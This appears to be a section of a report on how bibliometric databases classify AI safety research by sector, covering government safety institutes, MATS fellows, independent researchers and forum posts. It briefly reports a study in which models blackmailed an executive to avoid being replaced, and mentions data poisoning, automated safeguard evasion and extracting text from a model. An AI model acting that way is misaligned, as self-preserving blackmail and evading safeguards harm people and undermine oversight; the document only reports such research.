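A paper's classification also depends on which affiliations its byline lists. Two of the academy's child organisations are universities, and ROR's *University of Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2018) gives one of them the types "education" and "funder". A student at that university who does research at one of the academy's institutes could name the university, the academy or both, so the same work could count as academic, government or both.

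Government research can also fall outside the government category. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, has the types "facility" and "funder", according to Rogue Scholar's *National Human Genome Research Institute (NCHGR)*. But a cancer research body with the same parent has only the type "government" in an example from ROR's *Relationships and hierarchies*.

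Even if the count were restricted to AI safety papers, the government share would still mostly measure national research organisations. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has 494 articles in ETO's AI safety ranking, which uses a broad definition of safety, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presented ten papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Anyone interested in safety institutes therefore has to count them by name.

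### Parent bodies and registry records

The British and American institutes are both part of larger government bodies, and a third body hosts the Japanese one.

| Institute | Parent or host | Earlier name | Parent's ROR types | Institute's own ROR record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | AI Safety Institute | Funder, government | Not found |
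| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | US AI Safety Institute | Funder, government | Not found |
| AISI Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | None | Not found | Not found |

As with the nonprofit labs, "not found" doesn't prove that no record exists. ROR's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) lists the UK Space Agency as DSIT's only child organisation, but UK AISI could have a record without a link to the department.

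DSIT has existed since 2023, but ROR added it only on 21 November 2025. Until then, matching software had no correct record for a paper that named the department. It could have left the affiliation unmatched or matched it to a related record, such as the "Government of the United Kingdom" or the department that came before DSIT.

ROR's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2018) lists 13 child organisations, but CAISI is not among them under either name. Several of the 13 are NIST's own laboratories, so an internal unit of a government agency can evidently have its own record.

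Japan's institute is harder to separate from related organisations. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) hosts it, according to the OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026). An organisation chart from AISI Japan (2026) shows 13 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, including IPA. AISI Japan's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists research projects under three of the other related organisations: the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and the National Institute of Informatics. Papers from these projects will normally name the organisation that did the research, so a search for AISI Japan would miss most of them. Crediting them all to the institute would also be wrong, because some projects, such as one on providing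 language data for training, go well beyond safety.

Statistics can count a government institute's papers as academic. Singapore's safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre, is based at Nanyang Technological University, so its papers count towards academia if their authors list the university as their affiliation.

### When the parent gets the credit

If a database credits a CAISI paper to NIST, the paper's sector is still correctly listed as government. However, the database then counts the paper with NIST's work on subjects such as physics, engineering and materials, so a reader can't tell how many of NIST's papers came from CAISI.

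This fallback works only if authors name the parent organization. If UK AISI has no ROR record and its staff write only "UK AI Security Institute, London", OpenAlex can't link the affiliation to DSIT and would leave it unmatched, as it would for a nonprofit lab without a record.

Adding the parent organization's name to every byline would correct the sector classification, and a separate ROR record would also make the institute visible in the statistics. Until then, analysts can search the original affiliation text, but they must allow for several versions of the name. UK AISI's *Blog* alone uses "AISI", "UK AISI", "UK AI Security Institute", "UK AI Safety Institute" and "UK Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", and bylines could vary just as much.

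Abbreviations are risky search terms because different institutes share them. Japan's institute also calls itself AISI, as the American one used to, and "CAISI" can mean either the American centre or the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A search should combine the abbreviation with a country or parent body.

### The name changes of 2025

GOV.UK's *AI Safety Institute* (2025), an entry in the UK government's register of organisations, lists the institute as closed on 14 February 2025 because its name changed, and links to the AI Security Institute as its successor. In June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a plan to "reform" the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. According to NIST (2025), CAISI still operates within NIST.

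ROR handles such changes in two ways, and the parent bodies' records include an example of each. NIST used to be the National Bureau of Standards, and ROR keeps the old name as an alias on the same record, so papers under both names can count towards one organisation. DSIT has its own record, which lists the earlier Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy as its predecessor. A chart based on separate records would show one organisation's output ending and another's beginning.

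An alias seems right for UK AISI, since the government describes the change as a new name. An alias is less clearly right for CAISI, which NIST describes as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Someone studying how much safety research the US government does might reasonably separate the periods before and after the change, while someone counting a team's output would combine them.

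Neither choice affects the government share, because the sector is the same before and after. But the name change can cause errors in searches by name. A search for "AI Security Institute" misses the British institute's earlier papers, and a search for "AI Safety Institute" misses the later ones and returns papers from other countries. The old name can also keep appearing after the change, since a paper that staff wrote in January 2025 could be published under it months later. Stanford HAI's 2026 report, published ten months after the American change, still lists "USAISI at NIST" among the operational institutes.

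### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI's blog lists 41 posts from 2 February to 26 October 2026. They fall into four groups based on their titles and summaries, although a few could go in more than one.

| Kind of post | Posts | Would a scholarly database record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Studies, benchmarks and evaluations of models | 24 | Only if there is also a paper or preprint |
| Software tools and engineering | 6 | Usually not |
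| Reports on an incident during the institute's own testing | 2 | Usually not |
| Grants, partnerships, international meetings and policy | 9 | No |

Only one of the 41 summaries mentions a new paper by the institute, on how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter its user. Other posts probably have preprints too, such as the one on an automated method for getting past models' safeguards. If each of the 24 research posts has at most one paper, a database could list between one and 24 papers. Looking up each title would settle the number and take an afternoon.

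The institute's most distinctive work is its posts evaluating particular models. In 2026 these included evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Governments and developers can use such results within days, so the institute has little reason to wait for a journal to publish them.

The institute also publishes in traditional outlets. Its study of how conversational AI persuades people appeared in *Science* in December 2025. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists ten papers, apparently including one at a workshop. Databases are likely to include the journal article and the main conference papers, but they may include the workshop paper only as a preprint.

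At least five of the ten papers involved outside partners, so how much credit government receives depends on the counting rule. UK AISI describes itself as a contributor to two of them, a checklist for building benchmarks and a benchmark for coding agents. Whole counting would give government full credit for these papers even if only a few authors were institute staff.

Another of the ten papers, on filtering harmful material out of training data, was a collaboration with EleutherAI, which also has no confirmed ROR record. A paper written only by two such organisations could appear in OpenAlex without any known institution.

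The classification of research done with developers can depend on the counting method. UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, together studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data. Whole counting would credit the paper to both government and industry. The rule that Aitken and colleagues used would classify it as industry, and a paper by the institute alone as academic.

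### Grants to outside researchers

UK AISI also pays other people to do research. In April 2025 it named 20 recipients of grants for "systemic safety", research on making society more resilient to AI, after inviting applications for up to £200,000 each. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a funding programme with £27 million from the institute and its partners. It also funded Epoch AI to interview researchers about the automation of AI research.

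Papers funded by a government safety institute's grants count under the sector where the authors work. A university team's paper counts as academic and one from Epoch AI counts as nonprofit, even if the research would not have happened without the grant.

If each of the 60 alignment projects led to two papers, all from universities and nonprofits, those 120 papers would add nothing to the government share. That is 12 times the number of papers the institute presented at NeurIPS 2025. Readers of a count by affiliation could then conclude that government plays a minor role in alignment research, even though it pays for a good deal of it.

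The affiliation count is still valid, because it measures who did the research. Classifying grant-funded papers as government research would create a worse problem, since public money also supports much ordinary university research. It would also be inaccurate for the Alignment Project, which gets some of its money from partners. Separate columns for authorship and funding are better, so that a university paper with a UK AISI grant is academic by author and partly government by funder.

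### How complete is funder data?

Funder data can fill the second column only if the authors acknowledge the grant, the publisher passes the information on, and a database links the funder's name to an identifier. That identifier must also be specific enough to separate the institute's grants from those of the rest of government.

The last step is a particular problem for UK AISI. DSIT has an identifier in Crossref's list of funders, but researchers might acknowledge the institute, the department or the Alignment Project. A database that files all three under DSIT gets the sector right but does not record the programme. If it recognises only the department's name, it misses papers that acknowledge only the institute or the Alignment Project.

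Parent links between funders are also unreliable. DSIT is responsible for UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, which has the types "funder" and "government" in ROR. But ROR doesn't list it as a child of DSIT, so a search that starts from DSIT and follows ROR's links would miss its grants. A search that uses only one Crossref funder identifier could also miss grants, because some funders have several. The ROR record for the Chinese Academy of Sciences has 11.

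Analysts can identify funded projects from lists of grants instead of papers' acknowledgements, but the lists can be out of date. 360Giving's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, part of an open database of British grants, covers 27,920 DSIT grants to organisations, worth about £4.8 billion. The earliest dates from 2011, long before the department existed, so the data must include grants from its predecessors. The latest dates from 28 March 2024, more than six months before UK AISI opened applications for its systemic safety grants, so the list contains none of the 80 awards from the institute's two programmes. Even if the list included them, they would make up about 0.3% of the entries, and an analyst would still have to find the resulting papers.

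For now, funder databases are too incomplete to measure the institutes' part in alignment research. For 80 awards, a more reliable method would be to start from UK AISI's announcements, ask each recipient for a list of papers and check the acknowledgements. The conference data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety* already link some papers to programmes and funders, so such checks are practical for a field of this size. This method would still miss papers that are years from publication, which matters most for the 60 alignment projects announced in 2026.

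## Independent researchers and training programmes

OpenAlex, the AI Index and ETO have no category for independent researchers. A paper written only by independent researchers is usually grouped with papers of unknown sector, most of which probably come from universities. Participants in training programmes are also hard to classify, because a programme can end long before its papers come out.

### What the databases record

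The table shows what each source's rules imply for a paper with one author.

| What the author writes | OpenAlex | ETO | AI Index sector chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Independent researcher, London" | No institution, but the UK as country | Null type | Left out |
| The name of a nonprofit training programme | Nonprofit if the programme has a ROR record, otherwise usually no institution | Nonprofit or null, for the same reason | Nonprofit or left out |
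| Nothing | No institution or country | Null organisation | Left out |

ETO's documentation has no rule for the phrase "independent researcher". Its software might discard the phrase or treat it as the name of an organisation, but the organisation type should be null either way, because no such organisation has a ROR identifier. ROR (2026) recommends that individuals use ORCID, a system of identifiers for people, and that independent researchers enter their affiliation as plain text. An ORCID identifier helps identify the author but doesn't show which sector the paper belongs to.

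The word "independent" can also cause a false match. SSRN, a preprint server popular with social scientists, uses the text "Independent - affiliation not provided to SSRN" for authors who don't give an affiliation. Jeppsson (2026) reported in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council) and example use of LLM* that OpenAlex had matched this text to Oldham Council, a local authority in northern England. The council had about 400,000 links to authors' works, and in one search it ranked third in the world for research on metals and thin films. An AI policy paper with the same affiliation text would have counted as British and presumably as government research. OpenAlex has since replaced its matching software, which may have fixed the problem.

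### Why "unknown" does not mean "independent"

Papers listed without an institution may still come from researchers who have one. Most of the papers with unknown affiliations that Maganur and Kejriwal checked by hand were academic. Publishers and databases lose affiliations that authors printed, as Jahn found for millions of journal articles.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 papers have only independent authors, and a database lacks affiliations for all 40 and for 35% of the other 960. The "unknown" group then contains 376 papers, about 11% of which are by independents. Counting the whole group as independent would put the independent share of all papers at 37.6% instead of 4%.

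The mistake would also distort trends. If the database had been missing only 5% of the other papers a few years earlier, the unknown group would have had 88 papers. Independent research would seem to have more than quadrupled since then, even though independent researchers wrote 40 papers both times.

The unknown group also omits papers that independents wrote with a university coauthor, because these look purely academic. SSRN's placeholder text shows that even the word "independent" can be misleading, since an author with a university job could have left the affiliation blank.

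### Inferred affiliations

The AI Index's country data may include affiliations inferred from an author's recent papers, as Stanford HAI notes in a footnote. A former student's independent paper could therefore be counted under the country of their old university.

OpenAlex's documentation doesn't describe any such inference. Stanford HAI uses the list of countries that OpenAlex attaches to each author of a paper. According to OpenAlex's *Authorships*, this list comes from the institutions that the software finds in the paper's affiliation text or, if it finds none, from the address. An older page, OpenAlex's *Authorship object*, names the same two sources.

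Stanford HAI may have meant OpenAlex's author profiles, which draw on a person's other papers. Another of Stanford HAI's footnotes gives an author's "limited publication record" as one reason for an unknown country, which would make sense only if someone had looked at the author's other papers. However, most university researchers have earlier papers with an affiliation, so routine inference from those papers should have filled many of the gaps that remain in the country data. Such inference probably happens rarely, if at all.

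### One career under three rules

Suppose that Mara, an invented researcher, writes three papers on her own.

- **Paper A:** She writes and publishes it as a doctoral student and names her university.
- **Paper B:** She leaves the university, writes the paper without an employer and calls herself an independent researcher.
- **Paper C:** She writes it in a nonprofit training programme. An AI company hires her before the paper appears, and she names the company.

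| Paper | Affiliation when the work was done | Affiliation printed | Latest affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Academia | Academia | Industry |
| B | Independent | Unknown | Industry |
| C | Nonprofit | Industry | Industry |
| Industry's share of papers with a known sector | 0% | 50% | 100% |

OpenAlex and ETO both use the affiliation printed on the paper. In ETO's example, a professor's papers from Georgetown still count for Georgetown after the professor moves to Oxford. The rule is sensible for a large database, but it gives the company credit for Paper C, which it neither funded nor supervised. If Mara had named both the programme and the company, whole counting would have given one credit to each sector. The same could happen if she named the programme on the preprint and the company on the conference version, because ETO combines the author information from both versions.

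A researcher's affiliation when the work was done is the best guide to who supported the research. Databases don't collect it, so an analyst would have to read the footnotes, look for a CV or ask the researcher.

An analyst who used OpenAlex's author profiles would apply the latest-affiliation rule. According to OpenAlex's *Overview*, a profile's "last known" institution comes from the author's most recent work and is empty if that work has no known institution. Paper A would therefore count as academic at first, have no sector after Paper B came out, and count as industry after Paper C came out.

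OpenAlex's *Author object* describes an older field that skipped papers without an affiliation, so Mara would still have been listed at her university after Paper B. Paper B would then have counted as academic until the company's name appeared on Paper C. Both the older and current versions can help show where researchers work now, but neither is suitable for classifying their old papers.

Real careers can be just as hard to classify. Johannes Treutlein joined the training programme MATS in 2022. The programme connected Treutlein with a mentor, Evan Hubinger, who was then at the nonprofit MIRI, and Treutlein wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with him. Treutlein later started a doctorate at a research centre in Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which also lists Hubinger at Anthropic. The latest-affiliation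 rule would credit Treutlein's and Hubinger's shares of the paper to a company.

### MATS and its papers

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive a stipend, money for computing and a mentor, and over 80% get into a 6- to 12-month extension. MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, is an independent US charity, so "nonprofit" is the right type for papers that name it.

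MATS reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 papers, and these numbers have grown quickly. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a call for applications, reported 446 fellows and over 150 papers, and a June notice from MATS (2026) reported more than 500 researchers and 200 papers.

These are effectively whole counts, because a paper counts in full even if only one author was a fellow. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which MATS features on its website, has 19 authors, and MATS singles out one of them, apparently as the fellow. Fractional counting by author would give the programme at most 1/19 of that paper (about 5%). For a 2026 paper on extracting hidden reasoning from commercial models, MATS singles out two of eight authors, so the programme's share would be 25%.

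*How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits MATS with 48 conference papers, about a fifth of the output MATS reports. The rest may include preprints, workshop papers, papers at other conferences and papers that another organisation led.

MATS's list of featured research gives authors and dates but no affiliations. On a paper, a fellow could reasonably give their affiliation as MATS, a university where they are still enrolled, or "independent researcher". The choice matters because mentors work at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, and in government at the UK AI Security Institute.

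Suppose a MATS fellow writes a paper with one mentor from Anthropic. If the fellow lists MATS as their affiliation and the database recognises it, whole counting gives one credit to nonprofits and one to industry. If the fellow writes "independent researcher" instead, the paper looks like purely industry research. If that independent fellow's mentor were from the UK AI Security Institute, and the database recognised the institute, the paper would look like purely government research. The same programme can therefore add to several sectors' totals without adding to the nonprofit share.

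The affiliations fellows list on their papers also affect whether a database can recognise the programme, because ROR looks for an organisation's name on published research before adding a record. If most fellows listed only their universities, MATS would have less evidence to support a record, however many papers it supported.

### Where MATS alumni go

According to MATS, 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its June notice gives 80%, but only for people who finished before 2025, so the two figures don't show a decline. About 10% of those pre-2025 alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. Alumni have joined Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Mila and many other organisations.

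Unlike these percentages, an older survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) shows how many alumni were working independently. It covers 72 people, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29%, about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. People without a job in the field may have been less likely to reply, and many of those 21 could have found an employer since early 2024. Still, independent work was a common next step for these early fellows.

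A survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 is less useful for this purpose. Its 123 respondents were self-selected, and the published analysis sorts employers into AI safety organisations, leading AI companies, government and academia, with no group for independent researchers. The table also puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, which is inconsistent with the 50–80% or more given in the written summary.

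### How many alignment researchers are independent?

There seems to be no recent estimate of the number of independent alignment researchers. The closest is in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which looked up everyone who had written on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in roughly the previous six months. It put about 80 people in a group called "Other", which included independents, some academics and participants in programmes such as MATS.

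That sample therefore included fewer than 80 independents. The same author estimated that the whole technical field had about 300 full-time workers that year. If that total includes the "Other" group, independents made up less than about 27% of it. But the method would have missed anyone who didn't write on the forum, so the field may have had more than 80 independents.

The author's update, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, has no "Other" group. It adds up estimated staff at 70 technical organisations, which the author found with web searches and an AI research tool and checked on their websites. The total is 620 full-time workers at organisations active in 2025. Two of the 70 entries are individual people, but the method has no systematic way to find others. MATS is listed with 20 workers, far fewer than the roughly 120 fellows in its summer 2026 cohort, so the estimate probably covers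 its staff and leaves out most fellows. In reply to a comment about undercounting, the author said an "other" category might return.

In spring 2026, MATS also paid a contractor to map the field's organisations and their staff and spending. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), explain why even this kind of count is difficult. One person held senior positions at four organisations and could easily have been counted four times, while the contractor isn't in the count. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research groups, pays living stipends to some researchers who may not be on any organisation's staff list. A formal report was due later in 2026, but a census that starts from organisations will tend to miss people who don't belong to one.

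A count of independent researchers could start from papers instead. Leiden Madtrics' *Independent researchers* describes a study of the social sciences and humanities that took this approach. The team searched OpenAlex for articles with at least one independent author, then collected those authors' other publications. Many of these authors had started at a research organisation, and some moved back and forth between independent and academic work. The number of independent authors seemed to be growing, but the team couldn't tell how much of the growth came from changes in the data.

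The same method would work for alignment research, which has few enough papers to check by hand. An analyst could search the original affiliation text for phrases such as "independent researcher", remove placeholders like SSRN's, and read the PDFs of papers that have no affiliation text. This would count people who have published as independents, including some who did so only once between jobs.

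## Preprints, forum posts and laboratory blogs

Much alignment research is only on arXiv, which OpenAlex and ETO's Merged Academic Corpus both include. The AI Index counted about 62,500 AI publications from 2024 in arXiv and similar repositories. Preprints tend to drop out of the statistics when an analyst removes papers without a known affiliation from a sector chart or uses a database that covers only journals, books and conference proceedings. Most posts on the Alignment Forum, on LessWrong (a larger discussion site that shares many posts with it) and on organisations' own websites never enter a publication database.

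The AI Index's count of 62,500 can include papers that have since appeared in a journal or at a conference. Stanford HAI warns that the venues for the most recent year may be out of date, because many papers go on arXiv before they are formally published. Some of the 2024 papers will therefore move to another group in future editions.

### What gets a document into a database

OpenAlex builds its catalogue from records, which are structured descriptions of documents with separate fields for details such as the title, authors and date. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists Crossref, PubMed, DataCite, arXiv and a directory of open-access journals as indexes that supply them. A publisher creates a record when it registers an article with Crossref and gets a DOI. An author can also create one by depositing a paper in a repository, such as arXiv or a university's online archive. OpenAlex collects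 records from repositories through a standard sharing protocol. It tracks about 7,000 repositories, and roughly 44% of its works have a copy in at least one.

OpenAlex used to use repositories mostly to add details to papers it already had from publishers. Since the Walden rebuild, it has created new works directly from repository records, according to its *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*. The same notice describes a long-standing bug that left many of these records with the wrong repository or none. OpenAlex corrected about 44 million works, so a chart of papers by venue could change after the fix even if researchers published as before.

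A LessWrong post has a title, an author and a date, but LessWrong doesn't register DOIs and doesn't appear to be among the repositories that OpenAlex harvests, so OpenAlex has no record to collect. An older web report could still have entered OpenAlex without a DOI. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* explains that the catalogue began with the final dataset of the Microsoft Academic Graph, which tried to cover all scholarly literature on the internet until Microsoft discontinued it in 2021.

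In November 2025 OpenAlex added more than 190 million works from DataCite and thousands of repositories. OpenAlex's *xpac* says that these works' data is generally of lower quality, so OpenAlex's programming interface leaves them out unless the user asks for them. Two analysts could therefore get different counts from the same database on the same day. According to OpenAlex, arXiv was already a core source in January 2025, so most arXiv papers shouldn't be affected, but a report that an institute deposits only in a small archive could be left out.

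ETO counts peer-reviewed publications, working papers and other works from journals, preprint servers and similar venues. ETO may still fail to identify a document in its corpus as safety research, because its classifier relies mainly on titles and abstracts, and ETO has no abstract for 51% of its articles. ETO's data are unsuitable for counting papers by venue, because when its sources list several venues for a paper, ETO keeps the name that comes last in dictionary order. In ordinary alphabetical order, a paper listed under both arXiv and NeurIPS would go under NeurIPS, but one listed under arXiv and AAAI would go under arXiv.

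Scopus and Web of Science select whole journals, book series and conference proceedings, then add the papers in them. Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*, worked with OpenAlex's team to measure how much this method leaves out. About 68% of OpenAlex's works from 2013 to 2022 were not in a source that the researchers could match to Scopus. This figure is probably a little too high, since errors in the data prevented some matches. The difference was largest for reports, of which Scopus had six and OpenAlex had 203,869.

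OpenAlex had wider coverage but poorer data. It listed no country for over 50 million of its roughly 94 million works from that decade, so more than half could not appear in a chart by country.

### Where each kind of output appears

The table shows where an analyst should expect to find six kinds of output, and why. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

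| Output | OpenAlex | Research Almanac | Scopus and Web of Science | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Usually, through a DOI or an arXiv copy | Usually, through OpenAlex, arXiv or Semantic Scholar | Yes, if they cover the proceedings | Yes, its software searches proceedings sites |
| arXiv preprint | Yes, arXiv is a source | Yes, arXiv is a source | Not in the main collections, which exclude preprints | Yes, its software searches arXiv |
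| Forum post | Usually not, because it has no DOI or repository record | Usually not, because its sources collect scholarly papers | No, forums are not among the venues they select | Sometimes, if papers cite it |
| Laboratory web article | Usually not, because it has no DOI or repository record | Usually not, because its sources collect scholarly papers | No, company sites are not among the venues they select | Sometimes, if it looks like a paper or papers cite it |
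| System card | Only if there is a copy on arXiv or in another repository | Only if one of its sources has a copy | No, it has no journal or proceedings | Sometimes, as a PDF |
| Institute report | Only if it has a DOI or a repository copy | Only if one of its sources has a copy | Rarely, because they mostly cover journals, books and proceedings | Sometimes, as a PDF |

The entries for OpenAlex and the Almanac follow from their lists of sources. Those for Google Scholar are less certain, because Google publishes advice for website owners but no list of what Google Scholar covers.

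ICML and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, don't assign DOIs to their papers, so OpenAlex's records of many of them may come mainly from arXiv.

The selective databases also include some preprints. Scopus shows some on authors' profiles, and Web of Science has a separate preprint index. *OpenAlex indexing*, an announcement from the server Preprints.org, lists Web of Science among the databases that cover the server. An analyst who searches only the main collections will still miss these preprints.

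OpenAI has put some of its system cards on arXiv, including the one for its o1 model, so databases can include those but omit cards that exist only on a company's website.

Google Scholar is the most likely index to find a post or web article. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, suggests that it may be the only index as large as OpenAlex. But Google Scholar has no bulk download and doesn't classify organisations by type, so it is almost useless for calculating sector shares, though it can help check whether a particular document is visible.

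### How much alignment research is outside the databases?

The most detailed count by venue is now old. It comes from *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022), which collected alignment writing from many places.

| Where it appeared | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 2,138 |
| Blogs | 1,326 |
| arXiv | 707 |
| Reports available only as PDFs | 323 |

The Alignment Forum had three times as many items as arXiv, but not necessarily three times as much research, since a post can be much shorter than a paper. Adding the rows together could count the same piece twice, because it can appear on both a blog and the Forum.

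Theoretical work tended to appear on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. A database that includes only arXiv would therefore make the field look more applied than it was.

Collecting this material by hand also creates errors. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter forum version of the study, reports a surprising but spurious fall in the number of recent arXiv papers. The team later corrected the published dataset.

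Other evidence from the period suggests that the Forum was important. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called it their primary platform for sharing research. Riedel and Deibel built an earlier collection, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, to help donors assess organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI. Of its 358 web items, 161 were posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, but that proportion means little because the team had no systematic way of choosing web content.

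The best recent collection is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its *Methodology* describes a search of several kinds of source:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and LessWrong posts about AI
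- newsletters, conference pages and a year of Twitter

The search produced about 3,300 candidate links, and the final review includes roughly 800 of them. The previous two editions had about 300 and 200. Arb Research attributes the increase to growth in the field and a more thorough search. If the field grew 20% a year, as Arb estimates, 300 links would have become only about 360, so most of the increase probably came from the more thorough search.

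The review groups its links by research agenda and mixes papers with posts, so it has no count by venue. An analyst could produce one from its public data by sorting the links by website. About half of the 14 outputs listed for Google DeepMind are forum posts or web articles. That list is too small to represent the field, but it shows that companies also publish in these places.

Even this review probably misses a lot of early work. Arb Research tried to include ideas that are not yet ready for a paper, but says it mostly failed. The review also excludes private documents and Discord discussions.

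Companies also publish research on their own websites. *How much of AI labs research is safety* found 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. It then used a language model to judge from the titles which of these were about safety. Anthropic has far more posts on its blog than articles in ETO's company tracker, while OpenAI has far fewer posts than articles. Neither source is complete, and an analyst who used only one would badly misjudge at least one of the companies.

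*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 known papers. Its creator collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them, then had a language model read the roughly 3,000 that were most clearly about safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator notes that it underrepresents blog posts and other work that isn't on arXiv. It is useful for finding papers, but it can't show how much of the field publishes elsewhere.

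### Two studies that began on the web

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* on its website. The researchers gave 16 models access to email in simulated companies and found that some would blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The study did not appear on arXiv until October, so for about four months OpenAlex and ETO had no obvious way to record it.

Once the study was on arXiv, it became an ordinary preprint, and a database that had its authors' affiliations would count it towards industry. Databases would presumably date it from October. That doesn't change the year this study is counted in, but a study that went online in November and on arXiv in February would be counted in the wrong year.

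Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* on the Alignment Forum in March 2025. SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful requests, found that a simpler method worked better, and made SAE research a lower priority. There seems to be no arXiv version, so the study is probably missing from OpenAlex, the Almanac and the AI Index.

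Leaving out posts therefore affects industry as well as nonprofits and independent researchers. In this case, industry loses credit for an experiment that other researchers may well have used to decide what to work on.

Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing in both places. Kirchner and colleagues put a full manuscript on arXiv and a shorter version on the forum, where they asked anyone using their data to cite the manuscript. The citations then go to a document that databases can count.

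### Should posts count?

The main argument for counting posts is that some contain original research published nowhere else. Excluding them also distorts which topics appear to receive attention. One example is AI control, the study of how to get useful work from AI systems that might be trying to get around safety measures. Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control in a single year, while the earlier sections' count of papers at three machine learning conferences includes only nine from 2019 to 2026. Many of the 22 are preprints, and the two sources define the topic differently, so posts explain only part of the gap. Even so, someone relying on conference papers could conclude that hardly anyone studies control.

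Quality is a weaker reason to exclude posts than it seems. Databases already include arXiv preprints, which don't need peer review. Many papers may also be weak, and nobody removes those when calculating a sector's share. The creator of the database of nearly 4,000 safety papers thinks that most of them are not substantive and that their authors wrote them mainly to advance academic careers, though this is one newcomer's opinion.

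Posts lack some of the checks that papers usually get. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) on LessWrong reported that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of three outputs in one section, although their links worked. A critique listed there didn't seem to exist. The public comments let a reader point out the errors, but only after publication.

Deciding what counts as one post is also hard. OpenAI's system cards can run to 60 pages, while a forum post may be a few paragraphs. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Treutlein wrote with Hubinger, is one paper on arXiv and a series of seven posts on the Alignment Forum. Counting each post separately would credit the same work seven times.

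Announcements cause a similar problem. Arb Research's list for OpenAI includes both *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and OpenAI's web article about the same research. Including both is reasonable in a reading list, but a count of research should include the work only once.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) had to decide which informal publications to count when it examined research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", a series of informal notes on interpretability, because Anthropic's website linked to them as papers. This rule is easy to apply, but the way a company labels work on its website can affect how much research it appears to produce.

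The hardest problem in calculating sector shares is finding out where the authors work. Many forum posts give a username but no employer. Arb Research's list includes authors called "joshc" and "abhayesian", and an analyst would have to look up each one. The list's headings don't reliably show affiliation either. The Anthropic heading includes "The Soul Document" by Richard Weiss, a user outside the company who had extracted the text from one of its models. An analyst who relied on the heading would count his post as industry work.

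Posts are also less permanent. Their authors can change or delete them, and a company can break old links when it reorganises its website. Arb Research invites readers to report mistakes so that it can edit the review. Two people who count the review's links on different days could therefore get different totals. arXiv keeps earlier versions of a paper, which makes a count easier to repeat.

Whether to include posts should depend on the purpose of the count. An estimate of safety's share of all AI research should exclude them, because nobody has a matching count of blog posts about the rest of AI, and including them would inflate safety's share. A study of who does alignment research should include posts that report a new result or develop a new argument, but count them separately from papers and merge different versions of the same work. Readers could then see how much the posts change the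 result.

### DOIs for blog posts

Giving a post a DOI can create the missing record. Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, assigns DOIs to posts from the blogs it covers. *Walden*, an analysis of changes in OpenAlex that uses data from the Göttingen State and University Library, appears on its home blog and on Rogue Scholar, where it has a DOI. Authors can also upload a PDF to Zenodo, a general research repository, and get a DOI from DataCite.

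A post with a DOI can still be missing from some counts. OpenAlex may put a work from DataCite among the 190 million that ordinary searches leave out. The record also needs an abstract so that software can recognise the topic, and an affiliation so that the work can count towards a sector. A DOI also doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the post.

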